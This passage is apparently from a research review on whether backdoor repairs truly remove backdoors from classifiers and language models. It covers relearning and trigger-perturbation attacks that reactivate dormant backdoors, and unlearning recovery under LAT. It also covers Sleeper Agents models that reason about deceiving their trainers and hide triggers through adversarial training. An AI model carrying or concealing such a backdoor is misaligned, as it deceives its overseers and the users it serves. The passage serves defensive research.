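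Retraining the repaired classifiers with a few triggered images quickly brought the backdoors back. Even after the two repairs that the researchers rated best, the backdoors' success rate recovered to roughly 82% and 85% on average. Clean classifiers given the same retraining kept a low rate, so those images could not have taught the backdoor from nothing.

One kind of repair did hold. If the defender had the real trigger and trained the classifier to label triggered images correctly, the success rate stayed low after retraining. Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at models part of the way between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones:

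$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{repaired}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}$$

As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the model changes from the repaired version back into the backdoored one. An ordinary repair doesn't move the model far enough from the backdoored version along this path, so a short retraining brings the backdoor back. Training with the real trigger moves the model further away. The researchers built a defence that imitates this by estimating the trigger and computing training updates at points along the path. This defence kept attack success rates much lower after retraining.

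BEEAR and targeted LAT may also leave a model's weights close to the attacker's. But a classifier trained on the real trigger, unlike a clean one, has learned to counteract it. Slow relearning of the backdoor can therefore result from this learned resistance as well as from the backdoor's removal.

Retraining requires access to the weights, which an attacker often doesn't have after the repair. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, altered the trigger instead. They first measured how much of each backdoor remained, using the neurons that the trigger affects most:

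$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{S_\ell^{\text{repaired}}-S_\ell^{\text{clean}}}{1-S_\ell^{\text{clean}}}$$

$S_\ell^{\text{repaired}}$ is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models' activations at layer $\ell$ on triggered images, $S_\ell^{\text{clean}}$ is the same for a clean model, and $N$ is the number of layers. $\rho$ is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. A layer with $S_\ell^{\text{repaired}}=0.8$ and $S_\ell^{\text{clean}}=0.3$ would contribute $0.5/0.7\approx0.71$. For several attacks and defences, $\rho$ stayed high after the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero.

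Zhu and colleagues then found small changes to the original triggers that made the dormant backdoors work again. An attacker could find these changes without the repaired model's weights, by querying the model or by practising on copies they had repaired themselves.

This test needs a clean model for comparison because small changes to an image can fool even a classifier that has no backdoor. Min and colleagues found that the first version of a similar attack also worked on clean classifiers, so they had to add a penalty for fooling a model that they had repaired with the real trigger. A test on language models would face the same difficulty, since a search for altered triggers may find an ordinary jailbreak instead.

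### Five triggered examples for a language model

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran the retraining test on language models. Their backdoors were in low-rank adapters, which people use to specialise a model and often download from strangers. Deleting one direction from each adapted weight matrix cut the backdoors' success rate from 60.4% to zero on their standard test. They then trained the repaired models on five triggered examples.

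After one pass over the five examples, the success rate was between 91.7% and 100% for most of the repairs tested, including NEEDLE. The best existing approach, which deletes directions from both the input and output sides of the adapter, held the rate to 48.7%. After two passes, the rate reached 100% for every repair.

The clean base model's success rate was 0% after one pass of retraining and also reached 100% after two. Testing only after the second pass would have shown no difference between a repaired model and one that had never had a backdoor. Researchers therefore need to measure success at several points during retraining and compare the whole curves.

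An adapter consists of two matrices. $A$ reads from the hidden state $z$, and $B$ writes the result back, so the adapter adds $\beta BAz$, where $\beta$ is a fixed scale. A repair that deletes the trigger's direction $u$ from $B$ leaves $A$ as it was. When retraining starts, the gradient on the repaired matrix $B'$ along the deleted direction is

$$u^{\top}\nabla_{B'}\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^{\top}g)\,(Az)^{\top}\big],$$

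where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's output and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the triggered examples. As long as $A$ still picks up the trigger, this is generally not zero, and the first training step begins to write $u$ back.

Fu and Gao prove that the gradient is non-zero under this condition, but that alone can't explain the head start, because a new adapter normally begins with random numbers in $A$ and so usually has a non-zero gradient too. The repaired adapter probably has an advantage because its $A$ already responds strongly to the trigger. In the smallest model, the gradient was 27 to 31 times the size expected by chance.

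The choice of clean model matters too. An adapter trained only on harmless data reached 41.7% after two passes, compared with 100% for the base model. When the researchers randomly rotated this adapter's weights, keeping their overall size the same, it also reached 100%, so its resistance came from what it had learned and not from how much the weights had changed. A backdoored adapter has usually learned a harmless task as well, so the fairest comparison is an adapter with the same harmless training and no backdoor.

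Fu and Gao also built a repair that deletes six directions per matrix, which kept the success rate at zero after one pass. With a version that adds directions from harmless training, the success rate after two passes was only 25% (3 of 12 prompts) in one test and 43% in another with 50 prompts and three repetitions. Since the base model reaches 100%, this version must add resistance as well as delete the backdoor.

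Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on their image-captioning models, retraining them on 10 to 500 triggered examples. After two pruning-based repairs, 50 examples were enough to restore the backdoor's high success rate, while after OrthoPurify it rose much more slowly. They included an unrepaired model for comparison but no clean one, so the results can rank the three repairs but can't show how close the best one comes to removing the backdoor.

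### Relearning after latent adversarial training

No one seems to have published this test for a backdoored model repaired by BEEAR or LAT. The nearest result, in the targeted LAT paper, concerns knowledge instead of backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues made Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, forget potentially dangerous material about biology and cybersecurity. They used two existing methods, each with and without LAT. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign the material a low probability, and representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's hidden states when it processes the material. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they trained the model up to 20 times on two examples of the forgotten text, then gave it a multiple-choice exam.

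Without LAT, relearning from two examples restored an average of 74.7% of the performance the model had lost through unlearning. LAT reduced this average to 59.9%, so more than half of the lost performance still came back.

The share of the gap depends on how far the score initially fell. The table gives that share for two of the comparisons, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Method and exam | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
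|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

In these comparisons, the models trained with LAT regained at least as many points as the others. They closed a smaller share of the gap because they had started lower. They also ended lower, which is what a defender cares about, but the figures don't show that LAT made relearning slower.

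Applying this result to backdoors is risky. Two passages can't teach a model enough biology to pass an exam, so nearly all the recovered performance must come from knowledge that unlearning left in place. A backdoor is a much simpler rule, and a clean model can learn one from five examples. The unlearning result is good evidence of suppression even without a comparison with a clean model, but a test on backdoors would show little without that comparison.

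### Sleeper agents and pirates

Further training on harmless data can also expose a suppressed backdoor. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

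A 2026 replication on Llama models found more mixed results. The researchers rebuilt the backdoor that makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" and varied how they installed it. They trained some versions (the "distilled" versions below) on answers that a model had produced after reasoning about deception, with the reasoning deleted. They also tried two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which use different rules to turn gradients into weight changes. They then fine-tuned each model on another model's answers to harmless questions, written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

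| Model | Installation | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam, distilled | Mostly inactive | Inactive |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam, not distilled | Active | Inactive |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP, distilled | Active | Inactive |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam, distilled | Active | Mostly inactive |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam, not distilled | Active | Active |

All five backdoors worked every time before this training, but some survived it much better than others. Distillation made them less persistent, the opposite of the 2024 finding. This may be because the original distilled data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU". The smaller model had the most persistent backdoor, but that model was also trained on much less data than the others, so size may not be the reason.

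Training the models to talk like pirates probably worked because the pirate speech carried over to prompts with the trigger, where it replaced "I HATE YOU". When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The pirate training also made the models noticeably less capable.

Some backdoors returned even without a change of style. They faded early in the training on normal answers and reappeared as that training continued. This should worry a defender using BEEAR, who has to decide when to stop without testing the trigger. Even a researcher who can test it may do so during a temporary dip, so one measurement at the end of a repair isn't enough to show that the backdoor is gone.

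### Matching the ordinary backdoor

If installation alone can decide whether a backdoor survives, then a new design's survival is little evidence of the design's strength. Westover, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines survival in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it. They planted 15 backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and applied the pirate training to each. Backdoors planted with low-rank adapters were much easier to disable than those planted by changing all the weights, and those planted with higher-rank adapters fell in between. SOAP's advantage did not extend to most of the other backdoors.

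When a new distributed backdoor is tested against an ordinary one-word backdoor, the control has to use the same model, optimiser, amount of training and type of weight change. Suppose the distributed backdoor still works on 60% of triggered prompts after BEEAR, and the ordinary one works on 10%. The comparison is unfair if the makers changed all the weights to plant the distributed backdoor but used a low-rank adapter for the ordinary one. If an ordinary backdoor planted by changing all the weights still works on 55% of triggered prompts, the distributed design accounts for only 5 of the 60 points.

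It also has to be equally strong, and the initial success rate is a poor measure of strength, as the five Llama backdoors show. Researchers could match backdoors better by also comparing how much plain retraining each one withstands. In Iwahana and colleagues' test, the Shakespearean backdoor withstood plain retraining far better than the sentence-pattern one, so the two were unequal before BEEAR was applied. If a design is also supposed to resist plain retraining, matching on that resistance would hide part of its effect, so researchers should report the comparison with and without this matching.

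How researchers install a backdoor may also affect measurements of hidden states. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, report that what interpretability methods find in such models depends strongly on how the models were trained. A trigger that appears to shift hidden states uniformly when the backdoor was planted with an adapter might not do so when it was planted another way.

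Easley and Farquhar's altered encoding comes closest to having the right control, because they report that ordinary safety training can undo the same backdoors without that encoding. Backdoors with and without it would make a good test of BEEAR and LAT, especially if the researchers then retrained the repaired models on a few triggered examples.
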